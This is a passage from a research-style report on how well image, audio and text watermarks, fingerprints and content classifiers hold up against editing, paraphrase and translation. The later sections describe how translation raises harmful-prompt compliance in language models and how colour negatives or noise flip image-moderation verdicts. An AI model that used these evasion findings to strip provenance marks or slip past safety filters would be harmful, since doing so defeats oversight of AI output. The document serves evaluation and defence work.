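A service that already has a candidate record can use the safer test, because the record contains the payload. Someone checking whether an unfamiliar picture came from an AI model has no payload to check against. They could compare the decoded bits with every payload in a registry of *N* entries, but this raises the chance of a false match to as much as *NP*, as with fingerprints.

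The figure of one in a million also rests on the coin-toss assumption. Gowal and colleagues reject that assumption for deployed systems, citing evidence that decoded bits usually do not behave like fair coin tosses. They instead compare a picture's score with the scores of *n* unmarked pictures set aside for the purpose and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of those pictures that score at least as high)/(*n* + 1).

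If the service reports a mark only when *p* is at most 0.1%, the false-match rate stays at or below 0.1%, provided the pictures set aside resemble those the service will receive. This guarantee needs no assumption about individual bits, but it requires at least 999 unmarked pictures. A limit of one in a million would require at least 999,999.

The coin-toss formula fitted the available data for PixelSeal well. In 17,000 comparisons between bits decoded from unmarked pictures and unrelated payloads, no comparison had more than 158 matching bits, below the threshold of 167. But all the comparisons used the same 85 pictures. Finding no false match among them shows only that the false-match rate is probably below 4.2%, and Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that showing a rate below one in a thousand would take 3,688 pictures. The one-in-a-million rate is therefore theoretical, and nobody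 has confirmed it by measurement.

### Why some watermarks survive a crop

For the main robustness test, Kazempourradi and colleagues marked the same 85 images with 25 combinations of watermark and strength setting, then applied 14 transformations covering compression, resizing, centre crops, blur and brightness. They did not include flips or rotations, which Gowal and colleagues list among the commonly overlooked edits. They ranked only combinations that had an open licence, acceptable evidence on false matches and at least 95% of their bits correct after ordinary JPEG compression.

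Eighteen combinations qualified, and all of them survived the compression, resizing, blur and brightness changes. An older method, which hides bits in the strengths of wave patterns, did not qualify because it got only 51.8% of its bits right after JPEG compression, barely better than guessing. It comes from an open-source library that Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, has used to mark its output. A more elaborate method from the same library qualified. Most of the learned watermarks did worst on the smallest pictures, which have fewer pixels for each bit.

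Cropping produced the largest differences. The table shows the share of bits each watermark kept after the picture was cropped to the central quarter of its area, and the share the expected-payload test requires.

| Watermark | Embedded bits | Share that must match | Share correct after the crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustMark-Q | 100 | 74% | 51.0% |
| Video Seal | 256 | 65% | 50.3% |
| PixelSeal | 256 | 65% | 82.6% |
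| WAM | 32 | 94% | 96.4% |

TrustMark and Video Seal lost their messages completely, getting only about half the bits right, as guessing would. Even when about half of the picture's area remained, TrustMark got only 59.8% of its bits right.

TrustMark embeds its bits in a version of the picture scaled to 256 by 256 pixels, and its decoder is designed to read the pattern on the same grid. If someone keeps only the central quarter and the decoder scales it back up, the surviving pattern is twice its original size and its parts are in the wrong places. PDQ fails after a crop for much the same reason.

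The Watermark Anything Model (WAM) can read a watermark from part of an image. *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024) describes a detector that scores each pixel for whether it carries a mark and decodes a message there. Software keeps the pixels whose score passes a threshold, groups those with similar messages, and returns one message per group. A crop removes many of these pixels, but the rest still yield the message. For the same reason, WAM can recover several messages from a collage of marked pictures.

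WAM's lead in the table is less secure than it looks, because a short payload leaves little room for error. On average, WAM kept about 31 of its 32 bits after the crop, and the test requires 30. PixelSeal kept about 211 of 256 and needs 167, so a typical PixelSeal picture would pass by a wider margin even though it lost a larger share of its bits. The SynthID-Image study supports this, since matching payload bits after spatial edits detected only about 58% of WAM pictures, while using the size of the area that WAM flagged as marked detected 84%. WAM also withstood colour changes less well than several rivals, perhaps because the pattern it adds is strongly coloured.

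A watermark can tolerate crops similarly well without a trained network. *Where is the Watermark?* (Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein, 2025) divides a picture into blocks and describes each block with numbers that capture its coarse structure. A secret key splits the possible values into allowed and forbidden ranges, and the encoder nudges each number into the nearest allowed range. In an unmarked block, about half of the numbers fall into allowed ranges by chance, so a much higher share indicates a mark. After a crop, the software searches for the position where the blocks begin. It detected up to 91% of marked pictures with as much as half of the image gone. Bulychev and colleagues designed the mark to break under heavy editing, so that a map of the blocks shows where someone has altered the picture.

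A watermark is harder to read from a smaller part of an image. *What Breaks Local Watermarks?* (2026) tests watermarks that cover only one region, on average 9% to 15% of the image depending on the dataset, and reports better payload recovery from larger regions. *Mask Image Watermarking* (2025) presents a design that located marked regions more accurately than WAM at nearly all sizes.

### Rotations and second watermarks

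Until recently, benchmarks covered too few watermarks to show whether these weaknesses were general. The 2025 survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* describes WAVES (2024) as the first comprehensive benchmark of image watermarks, but WAVES tested only three. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 watermarks against 34 kinds of edit and attack, using 2,000 source images.

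Abud and colleagues' results agree with those of the smaller studies. Many modern watermarks tolerated moderate compression, blur, brightness changes and small crops. Larger geometric changes were among the most damaging edits, and many watermarks that did well in other tests failed after any rotation other than a quarter turn. The best remedy was *synchronisation*, in which the detector estimates how the picture has moved or turned and corrects for it. Abud and colleagues recommend watermarks with explicit synchronisation where ordinary processing is the main concern. Their thresholds come from the coin-toss formula, so the ranking of the watermarks is more reliable than the exact detection rates.

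They also studied the effect of adding a second watermark, which could happen without any intent to attack, such as when someone creates a picture with one company's AI service and edits it with another's. Most watermarks survived a second mark of a different kind. A second mark of the same kind usually erased the first, unless the two marks used different secret keys. This complicates standardisation, because if many companies adopted the same keyless watermark, the last service to process a picture would overwrite the earlier services' marks. Marks added later had almost no effect on watermarks built into the generation process.

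### Sound and video

AudioSeal, another watermark from Meta, comes in a base version and a streaming version. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested both on 46 audio clips, mostly speech, and more than 99% of the bits in each version were still correct after MP3 compression. They then converted the recordings to 8,000 samples per second, a rate typical of telephone calls, and back. The base version still had 99.9% of its bits correct, but the streaming version fell to 50.5%.

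A recording with 8,000 samples per second can hold only frequencies below 4,000 hertz. The streaming version puts most of its signal between about 4,000 and 6,000 hertz, so converting to that rate removes it, whereas the base version concentrates its signal below about 2,000 hertz. Someone choosing between the two from MP3 tests alone would miss this weakness.

Stronger video watermarks were not always more robust. At moderate strength, Video Seal kept all its bits after a common form of video compression. At almost three times that strength, it kept 95.4%, and the picture looked much worse. Kazempourradi and colleagues explain that compression damages strong patterns too, and that the decoder was not trained at that strength. The test used only six clips of 2.5 seconds each, so it is weak evidence for ranking the video watermarks.

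Even the computer that reads a watermark can change the result slightly. When the researchers decoded the same 13 files on two types of processor, two files gave different bits, though never more than 2 out of 256. The bits differed because the two machines converted colours differently before the decoder ran.

### Deliberate removal

None of these detection rates measures how hard it is to remove a watermark on purpose, because the training formula and the tests both average over a list of edits. Gowal and colleagues note that security against an adversary would require replacing the average with the worst case, and that training for this remains largely unsolved.

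Their threat model covers two main aims, removing a mark and forging one, and supporting aims such as copying the model or extracting its secret keys. These attacks are much easier when the attacker has the same picture with and without the mark. Google keeps SynthID-Image's models private and can limit how many queries a person makes. It aims to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to carry out at scale. Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible and that removal is particularly easy when a model is public.

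This limits what researchers can learn about security from independent benchmarks. They can test published watermarks thoroughly, but adversaries can study the same published models. A private system gives adversaries less to study, but it is also harder for independent researchers to evaluate.

Abud and colleagues also tested purpose-built removal methods, which damaged watermarks more than ordinary edits did for the same loss of picture quality. Regeneration was among the most destructive attacks on watermarks added after a picture was made. Such tests can show that a watermark is insecure, but not that it is secure, because someone may devise a better attack.

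### Using a watermark and a fingerprint together

A service that uses both a watermark and a fingerprint on the same picture misses only the copies on which both fail. Kazempourradi and colleagues marked the registered product photographs from their fingerprint benchmark with TrustMark and applied the same 35 transformations as before. TrustMark returned the right payload for 62% of the altered copies, a DINOv2-S fingerprint identified 61%, and at least one of the two succeeded for 69%.

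If the failures had been unrelated, the combination would have covered about 85% of the copies. The gain was much smaller because both techniques failed on large crops, rotations of 15 degrees or more, screenshots, and pictures placed on top of other photographs. They complemented each other on milder edits, where TrustMark worked better on added noise, text and emoji, and the fingerprint worked better on meme layouts, added borders and slight rotations.

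Replacing DINOv2-S with the 2021 challenge winner raised the coverage to 78%. Cropping damages TrustMark more than most other watermarks, so a more crop-tolerant one, such as WAM or PixelSeal, might catch more of the copies that the fingerprint misses. The joint test did not include either.

Accepting a match from either technique also means accepting the false matches of both. TrustMark's blind detector reported a watermark in 2.7% of altered pictures that had none. A service can remove nearly all of these errors by looking up the decoded payload in its registry. There are more than 2 quintillion possible 61-bit payloads, so if false payloads are spread fairly evenly among them, one would almost never match any of 100,000 registered pictures.

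The balance between the two techniques was different for sound and video. AudioSeal returned its exact payload for only 24% of altered recordings, while the Chromaprint fingerprint identified 67%, and at least one of them succeeded for 71%. In the earlier watermark test, the same version of AudioSeal had returned its exact payload 98% of the time. That test used mostly speech and milder edits, whereas the joint test used mostly music and included pitch and speed changes, which neither technique survived. A watermark's robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the edits tested.

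Video Seal passed the expected-payload test for 92% of altered clips, and adding the fingerprints barely raised that rate. A severe crop had erased the watermark from still images, but it survived crops of video, possibly because the software combines evidence from all the frames of a clip. Passing this test shows only that a clip matches a payload the verifier already expected, not that the software could have picked the right clip out of a registry.

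Watermarking can also interfere with fingerprinting, because embedding a watermark changes the image. Adding a TrustMark watermark alone moved 62.0% of the images past the match threshold of the ISCC Image-Code, so they no longer matched their unmarked originals. The same happened to 17.7% of images with SSCD, 5.7% with DINOv2-S and 0.3% with PDQ.

Kazempourradi and colleagues attribute the ISCC result to the step that trims plain borders. Many product photographs have a white background, and a faint pattern there changes how much the software trims. The effect may be smaller for photographs without plain backgrounds. The ISCC detected only 19% of altered copies when the registry held codes of the unmarked originals, compared with 47% when it held codes of the marked versions. A service that uses both watermarks and fingerprints should therefore add the watermark first and compute the fingerprint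 from the marked picture.

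## Experiments on paraphrased and translated AI text

Image watermarks can hide in small differences between pixels, but ordinary text has no such spare detail. Most text watermarks therefore rely on word choice, which paraphrase and translation change. Google already marks text from its Gemini models, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began watermarking text from their main products to comply with the EU's AI Act. In OpenAI's own tests, replacing a quarter of a passage with synonyms cut the detection rate from 92% to 17%.

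### The green-list test

A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) describes a watermark that changes this step. Before each draw, software uses a secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. It then adds a fixed bonus δ to the score of every green token, so the model chooses green tokens more often. The lists change at every step, so the watermark doesn't always favour the same words.

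If two words are equally likely and only one is green, a bonus of 2 raises the green word's probability from 50% to 88%. But if a red word has a probability of 99.9%, the same bonus for green words only lowers it to 99.3%. Text that allows little choice of wording, such as computer code or a famous quotation, therefore carries little watermark signal.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the green list for each position and counts the green tokens. In unmarked text, each token is green with probability γ, so a passage of *T* tokens contains γ*T* green ones on average, with a standard deviation of √(*T*γ(1−γ)). If the detector counts *G* green tokens, the test score is

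*z* = (*G* − γ*T*)/√(*T*γ(1−γ)),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the average for unmarked text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues report a watermark when *z* is above 4, which happens by chance about three times in 100,000. With γ = 0.5, a passage needs at least 16 tokens to reach a score of 4, even if every token is green.

With γ = 0.5, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens would contain 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If a passage of that length contains 150, its score *z* is 50/7.1, or 7.1, far above the threshold of 4. If a paraphrase leaves a fifth of the excess, the passage has 110 green tokens and the score falls to 1.4, which unmarked text often reaches. At this rate of 55% green, *z* equals 0.1√*T*, so an average passage would need 1,600 tokens to reach 4. The paraphrase weakens the signal, but a detector could still find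 it in a long enough document.

Changing a few words does much less damage. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a passage of 1,000 tokens, all green, in which an adversary changes 200. Each change can turn both that token and the next one red, because the next green list depends on the changed token. At worst, 600 green tokens remain, and the score is still 6.3. However, this calculation assumes an unusually strong watermark, since few real passages would start with every token green.

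### Tournament sampling in SynthID-Text

A green list changes how often the model uses particular words. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, avoids this on average. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, which presents the French AI company Mistral's own watermark, calls this family of methods *distortion-free*. These methods keep the model's probabilities and replace its random draws with numbers computed from a secret key and the preceding words.

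SynthID-Text does this with *tournament sampling*. The software draws several candidates from the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may appear more than once. A function based on the key and the last few tokens gives each candidate a value of 0 or 1. Candidates then compete in pairs, and the one with the higher value advances, with ties broken at random. The winners compete in further rounds, each using a different function, until one token is left and becomes the next token in the text. A tournament with three rounds starts with eight candidates.

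Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 90% and "grey" 10%, and the tournament has one round with two candidates. If "grey" has the value 1 and "overcast" 0, "grey" wins unless both candidates are "overcast", so its probability rises to 19%. If the values are reversed, "grey" wins only when both candidates are "grey", so its probability falls to 1%. If both words have the same value, the probability of "grey" stays at 10%. The four possible assignments are equally likely, so the average is exactly 10%. A green list with γ = 0.5 and a bonus of 2 would raise the average to about 17%.

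To detect the watermark, software recomputes the values of the tokens in the text and averages them. Unmarked text averages 0.5. In a one-round tournament, an even choice between two words raises the expected value to 0.625, while a choice with 90–10 odds raises it only to 0.545. SynthID-Text's signal is therefore also weaker where the model has less choice.

Tournament sampling preserves the model's style better than the green list does, but it is vulnerable to editing in much the same way. Its values depend on the chosen token and the few before it, and rewriting changes both. Google warns in its documentation that the detector's confidence can drop greatly when someone thoroughly rewrites or translates the text.

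### Rewording and paraphrase

OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, also adjusts the model's word choices according to a secret key, and it limits how much of the randomness the key may use up. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, at a target false-match rate of 1%, textGrain detected about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 English words each) and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics.

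樊 (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an interview with textGrain's first author, Xiang Li, includes separate figures for the effect of synonyms on 400-token texts.

| Share of text replaced with synonyms | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 17% |

Detection falls much faster than the share of original words, partly because each token's score depends on the tokens before it. If the score depends on the *h* preceding tokens, replacing a random share *r* of the text leaves (1 − *r*)^(*h*+1) of the scores intact. With *h* = 3, replacing a quarter of the tokens leaves only 32% of the scores unchanged. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a larger *h* gives better text, but each replaced word then changes more of the scores.

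The detection threshold also magnifies the effect of a weaker signal, because many passages were close enough to the threshold that a modest loss took them below it. If test scores follow a bell curve of constant width, OpenAI's detection rates imply that the average signal fell by only about a quarter after the lighter edit and by almost two thirds after the heavier one.

Synonym replacement is a simpler edit than paraphrase, which can also merge sentences and change their order. *DMark* (2025) tests two automatic paraphrasers on text from diffusion language models, which do not write strictly from left to right. This makes a green list hard to apply, because the previous token may not exist yet when the model chooses a token. DMark predicts the missing token, uses the tokens on both sides, or does both. The table shows detection rates after paraphrase at a false-match rate of 1%.

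| Watermark | General GPT model | Specialised paraphraser |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary green list | 17.0% | 29.6% |
| Predicts the missing token | 21.0% | 32.4% |
| Uses both sides | 29.6% | 45.8% |
| Does both | 51.2% | 72.6% |

The best version of DMark detected two to three times as many paraphrased texts as the ordinary green list, but at a stricter false-match rate of 0.5%, it detected only 41.0% and 61.6%. The comparison somewhat overstates DMark's advantage, because the ordinary green list suits these models poorly. After edits to 10% of the tokens, the ordinary green list and the version of DMark that only predicts the missing token detected 45% to 53% of texts, while the best version detected 95% to 97%.

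Some studies report the area under the curve (AUC), a more favourable-looking measure. This is the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *OpenMarkX* (2025) tests watermarks for models that anyone can download and run. Its method had an AUC of 0.90 after a paraphraser changed the wording and 0.87 when it also changed the order. Rival methods scored between 0.74 and 0.86.

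If both sets of scores followed bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.90 would mean detecting only about 30% of watermarked texts at a false-match rate of 1%, and an AUC of 0.74 would mean detecting about 8%. A school or newspaper that needs to avoid false accusations should therefore look at detection at a low false-match rate, which AUC does not show.

*OpenMarkX* tested watermarks against an adversary with access to the private detector or its key. Detection of 200-token texts fell to 3% for OpenMark and to zero for a green-list watermark. An outsider would normally have less access, but the result supports Li's argument, reported by 樊, that unlimited public access to a detector would help people revise text until the mark disappears.

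Other designers try to tie the watermark to meaning. SIR, a method from 2024, chooses each green list from a numerical summary of the preceding text's meaning. A paraphrased passage means nearly the same thing, so the detector tends to rebuild similar green lists. Paraphrasing can still weaken the watermark by replacing a green word with a red synonym. *OpenStamp* (2026), a watermark for downloadable models, also uses meaning. After a language model paraphrased watermarked text from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, OpenStamp had a higher detection rate than SIR for both models at a false-match rate of 1%. OpenStamp's results were worse without the part that aligns the watermark with meaning.

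Comparisons between commercial watermarks provide less evidence about paraphrase, and each company's tests favoured its own method. Mistral reports detecting its watermark in 91% to 95% of unedited 256-token outputs at a target false-match rate of 0.1%, a higher rate than for comparable versions of SynthID-Text and textGrain. According to Rijo, OpenAI found that its textGrain watermark matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but published no figures for that comparison.

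### Translation

A paraphrase usually keeps some runs of words, but a translation from English into German replaces nearly every token, and the German tokens have no particular connection to the English green lists. The detector builds new lists from the German text and finds about as many green tokens as in unmarked text. The expected *z* is then close to zero at any length, so a longer document does not help as it did in the paraphrase example. Names and numbers may survive, but the model had few alternatives when generating them, so they carried little signal even before translation.

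Experiments mostly support this. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) cites He and colleagues (2024), who translated watermarked outputs into other languages and saw detection AUC fall from 0.95 to 0.67, closer to the 0.5 expected from guessing than to reliable detection. Translating the text back into its original language does less damage because many of the original words return. It still weakens detection, since even a few changed words break the sequences that the detector checks.

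Zhiwei He and colleagues also tried to make the watermark survive translation by grouping words with the same meaning across languages and putting all the words in each group on the same list. If "cloud" is green at one point in an English text, the German "Wolke" should then be green at the matching point in the translation. This raised AUC after translation from 0.67 to 0.88. The method cannot preserve the whole signal because translators choose between several words, change their order and sometimes turn one word into a phrase.

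Mohamed and Gubri (2025) found that such multilingual watermarks fail in languages with less training data. They traced the problem to the model's vocabulary. A model may have a single token for a common English word but split its Bengali or Tamil equivalent into fragments, which software cannot easily group by meaning. Their alternative changes only the detection step, translating the suspect text back into languages the watermark supports better and testing those versions. Across 17 languages, this raised AUC by 0.19 on average and detection at a 1% false-match rate by 40 percentage points.

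Back-translation can work with any watermark, but the verifier has to translate every suspect passage, often into several languages. Each extra version checked also raises the chance of a false match, as with flipped versions of a picture.

Even without translation, a watermark that works in English may work less well in other languages. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) criticises earlier evaluations for using almost only English prompts and outputs. Its audit separates two problems that a single detection rate would combine: the mark may be weaker in a language, or the threshold may be wrong for that language even though the mark is strong. An operator can correct the threshold by testing on unmarked text in that language, but fixing a weak mark requires changing the watermark. Li similarly told 樊 that textGrain's method could work in Chinese but that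 OpenAI would have to retune settings developed for English.

*Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) tries to handle these differences while the model writes the text. Its method varies the number of tournament rounds according to how much choice each language's grammar allows at each point in the text. This may put the signal in better places, but it does not address later translation of the text.

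Translation can add a watermark as well as remove one. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word. If Claude translates a person's French essay into English, the English version could therefore test positive. A Claude essay could also test negative after translation by a model that doesn't watermark its output.

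### Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements

Anthropic published that explanation on 14 August 2026, when it was still planning the watermark for future Claude models. The watermark uses a version of SynthID-Text. The company reported no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's writing in internal tests, and said the watermark adds no hidden characters and does not identify the user.

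According to the announcement, detection is likely to fail on short passages, which contain too few word choices, and on factual answers and code, which often allow only one correct token. If someone asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, the few corrections may not carry enough signal to detect. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark but says that a rewrite replacing every word will remove it. A positive result shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point, not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it.

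Anthropic gave no detection or false-match rates in the announcement, so outsiders cannot tell how much editing counts as "light". By December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks. For six older models, the mark may be unreliable when a developer changes the randomness settings. According to the same page, a detector may find nothing after heavy editing, paraphrase or translation. Eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media and researchers, can apply to use the detector.

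Two years earlier, OpenAI had cited similar weaknesses in a text watermark that it had developed but not released. In the August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*, the company called the method highly accurate and effective against "localized tampering, such as paraphrasing". The watermark was less robust to translation and to rewording by another generative model, which OpenAI said made it trivial for bad actors to circumvent.

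This does not necessarily contradict the experiments above, because researchers often use "paraphrase" for the kind of model-based rewording that OpenAI put in the second category. OpenAI did not publish the test results behind its 2024 statement, so outsiders cannot check how much local paraphrasing the method tolerated.

OpenAI also worried that even a low false-match rate would produce many false matches across a large volume of text, and that a watermark could stigmatise non-native speakers who use AI to help them write in English.

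Commercial concerns may also have mattered. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the tool had been ready for about a year and that OpenAI had debated it internally for about two years. Willison (2024) cites a survey in the same report, in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival did not. In the survey, 69% expected cheating detection to cause false accusations. Willison argues that a watermark on one product puts its maker at a disadvantage, while determined cheats use another product.

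The EU's marking requirement weakens the commercial objection because it also applies to competitors, but it does not make the marks more durable. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still described text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. OpenAI is introducing textGrain by default only for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, while Anthropic marks text worldwide.

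Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reports that OpenAI limits its text watermark detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, partly because it can produce false matches and miss watermarks. Anyone can use OpenAI's tool for checking images and audio. Both companies now use text watermarks while openly accepting most of the weaknesses that OpenAI gave as reasons for waiting in 2024.

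### Detectors that use no watermark

A watermark detector works only on text marked with its own key. A teacher who receives an essay usually has no key and does not know which model the student might have used. Other detectors analyse the writing itself. One kind runs the passage through a language model to measure how predictable the words are, because models tend to use likely words more consistently than people do. DetectGPT, a 2023 method, makes small changes to a passage and checks whether they make it less probable, because AI-written text is often more probable than most slight variations of it.

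Companies such as Pangram and GPTZero train classifiers on examples of human and AI writing. These classifiers can learn many patterns at once, including words and phrases that models overuse. Anthropic gives "quietly" as an example of a word that AI models use more than a reader might expect. Unlike a watermark, these patterns are side effects of training, and they can change when a company releases a new model.

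Early detectors were often inaccurate even on unedited text. OpenAI reported at launch that its own detector recognised 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones, and withdrew it in July 2023. Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that paraphrasing cut DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6% at a false-positive rate of 1%. DetectGPT looks for text near a local peak in a language model's probability, and the paraphrased passages were no longer as close to one. Krishna and colleagues proposed that providers instead store their models' outputs and search them for passages with similar meanings.

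Newer commercial classifiers can do much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one on nearly 2,000 human-written passages and AI-written counterparts. Pangram had error rates close to zero on medium and long passages. It also largely withstood software designed to make AI writing look human, whereas GPTZero missed about half or more of the AI texts after the same treatment.

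Paraphrasing that defeats a watermark may not defeat a classifier. A paraphrasing model does not have the watermark key, so it removes the signal without replacing it. But its output is still machine-written, and a classifier trained on rewritten examples may detect that style. This advantage could disappear as models come to write more like humans, because a proven bound limits how well any detector can separate two kinds of writing that are nearly alike. The 2025 results cover only particular models and rewriting software, so they do not establish how Pangram performs on models from late 2026.

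AI-text detectors wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61.3% of these essays as AI-written, while they classified essays by American schoolchildren almost perfectly. The non-native writers used a narrower vocabulary, which made their sentences more predictable. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary, this rate fell to 11.6%.

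Liang and colleagues tested detectors from 2023, so their figures should not be applied to newer classifiers. The mechanism is still a reason for schools to ask for false-match rates on their own students' writing, including writing by second-language students, instead of relying on one overall rate.

Watermark detection does not depend on how simple the English is, so it avoids this bias against text that second-language writers wrote unaided. However, it can reveal that they used an AI model for translation or extensive language help. A student who develops an argument in Korean and asks Claude to translate it will submit a fully watermarked essay, and the detector cannot show that the ideas were the student's own.

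## Tests of content classifiers on reworded, translated and re-encoded material

Filters for hate speech, sexual imagery or dangerous requests are classifiers, like the AI-text detectors in the previous section. They have no stored original to compare with, so only training can make their results hold up when material is reworded, translated or re-encoded, and that training leaves large gaps. In 2026 tests, the best systems separated hateful statements from harmless ones fairly well in English but did little better than guessing in Arabic.

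### Where a classifier's invariance comes from

Training adjusts a classifier's network until harmful examples score high and harmless ones score low. This does not force a photograph and its greyscale version, or a threat and its Polish translation, to get similar scores. They will do so only if the training data contained both kinds of material or the network had already learned to represent them similarly.

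Whether an edit changes a classifier's verdict also depends on the original score. If the threshold is 0.5, an edit that lowers every score by 0.2 would clear a picture that scored 0.6 but not one that scored 0.9, so it would change more verdicts on borderline material than on blatant material. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that the average confidence of NudeNet, a nudity detector, on a set of generated images fell from 0.77 without added noise to 0.68 with light noise and 0.25 with the heaviest noise tested.

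Some languages have far more training data than others. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, counts 605 million Russian documents in one large collection of web text and about 280,000 Amharic ones. Spelling also creates gaps within a language. Many people write Hindi in Latin letters, and a language model processes that text as different tokens from the same sentence in Devanagari, the usual Hindi script. Image classifiers can have similar gaps. *UnsafeBench* (2024), a test of image-safety classifiers, found that those trained only on real-world images performed worse on AI-made ones.

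Complete invariance to edits would also be a mistake, because a small edit can make an unsafe image safe. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) pairs unsafe images with minimally edited safe versions, for example by replacing a weapon with a camera. A classifier that ignored every small change would get one image in each pair wrong. Invariance alone doesn't show that a classifier works, since one that labeled everything safe would be perfectly invariant but detect no unsafe images.

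### Hate speech in eleven languages

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured both errors for five open systems. Three were *guard models*, language models trained to judge whether a request or an answer is safe. The test cases came from HateCheck and its multilingual version, which native speakers wrote or checked. Each language had about 140 hateful statements without slurs, profanity or explicit insults, and at least 418 harmless cases that resembled hate speech on the surface, such as a sentence that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it.

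Each cell in the table gives the share of harmless cases flagged, followed by the share of hateful cases missed.

| System | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 53% / 61% | 4% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% / 42% | 44% / 52% | 58% / 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% / 15% | 43% / 50% | 23% / 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26% / 9% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
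| PolyGuard | 61% / 1% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

The keyword list had Hindi entries only in Devanagari, so it matched nothing in the romanised text, harmful or harmless. A comparison based only on false alarms would therefore wrongly suggest that the list treated Hindi speakers best.

PolyGuard missed far less hate than the large Qwen3Guard model, but it also flagged many more harmless sentences. AUC measures how well a model separates hateful from harmless sentences, independent of the threshold for flagging. In Arabic, both models had an AUC of 0.59, little better than guessing, so PolyGuard's lower miss rate there came from flagging more of everything. Both models separated the sentences much better in English, where the AUC was 0.87 for PolyGuard and 0.84 for Qwen3Guard.

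Moving from the small Qwen3Guard to the large one reduced both false alarms and misses in nine of the eleven languages. In Arabic and romanised Hindi, false alarms fell but misses rose. Training in a language was not enough to prevent these errors either, since PolyGuard's seventeen training languages include both Arabic and Hindi.

Sabadin and colleagues found that 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language performed reliably worse than individual native-speaking annotators. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators called 55% of the harmless cases hateful.

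Chance alone produces some gap between the best and worst languages. If a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, tests with 100 cases per language would still show a gap averaging 9.2 percentage points. PolyGuard's miss rates ranged from 0.7% to 40%, which is much too wide a gap for chance to explain. But developers built the guard models to screen requests to AI systems, not to moderate hate speech, so this test may understate how well the models do their intended job. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, which builds the kind of moderation system the paper argues for.

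Tests of requests to AI systems show similar gaps. *CultureGuard* (2025) reports F1 scores on PolyGuardPrompts, which contains the same prompts in different languages. F1 combines precision and the detection rate and has a maximum of 100. Llama Guard 3 scored 76 in English and 62 in Thai. Granite Guardian 3.1 scored 84 in English, 81 in Spanish and 61 in Thai. F1 scores do not show which kind of error increased, but *SingGuard* (2026), which presents another guard model, says that models often fail on such tests by flagging too few unsafe prompts in languages other than English.

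Refusals built into language models can weaken in the same way. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared 500 harmful English prompts with reworded versions in 44 languages. Four of the seven models tested complied with the translated versions 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as with the originals. Rewording also had an effect of its own, and Llama complied most often with the reworded English prompts.

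Many multilingual tests consist of machine-translated English. For example, *AprielGuard* (2025) translated its English benchmarks into eight languages because good multilingual ones were scarce. Sabadin and colleagues object that this measures how a system handles translated text rather than what people actually write. A classifier could do well on translated Hindi and still fail on the mixture of Hindi and English that people type to their friends.

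### Image services after changes of colour, blur and noise

In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial services: OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. They submitted 1,000 pornographic images to each service and kept the ones it flagged, between 91% and 99% of the total. They then applied seven simple transformations to the flagged images and counted how many the service now classified as safe.

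Converting the images to grey changed 1% to 4% of the verdicts, depending on the service, and swapping the colour channels changed 1% to 3%. Turning them into colour negatives changed 6% to 44%. For blur and noise, Alecci and colleagues used the strongest edit that kept the image above a given similarity to the original, where 1 means identical. At a limit of 0.6, one kind of noise changed 30% to 46% of the verdicts.

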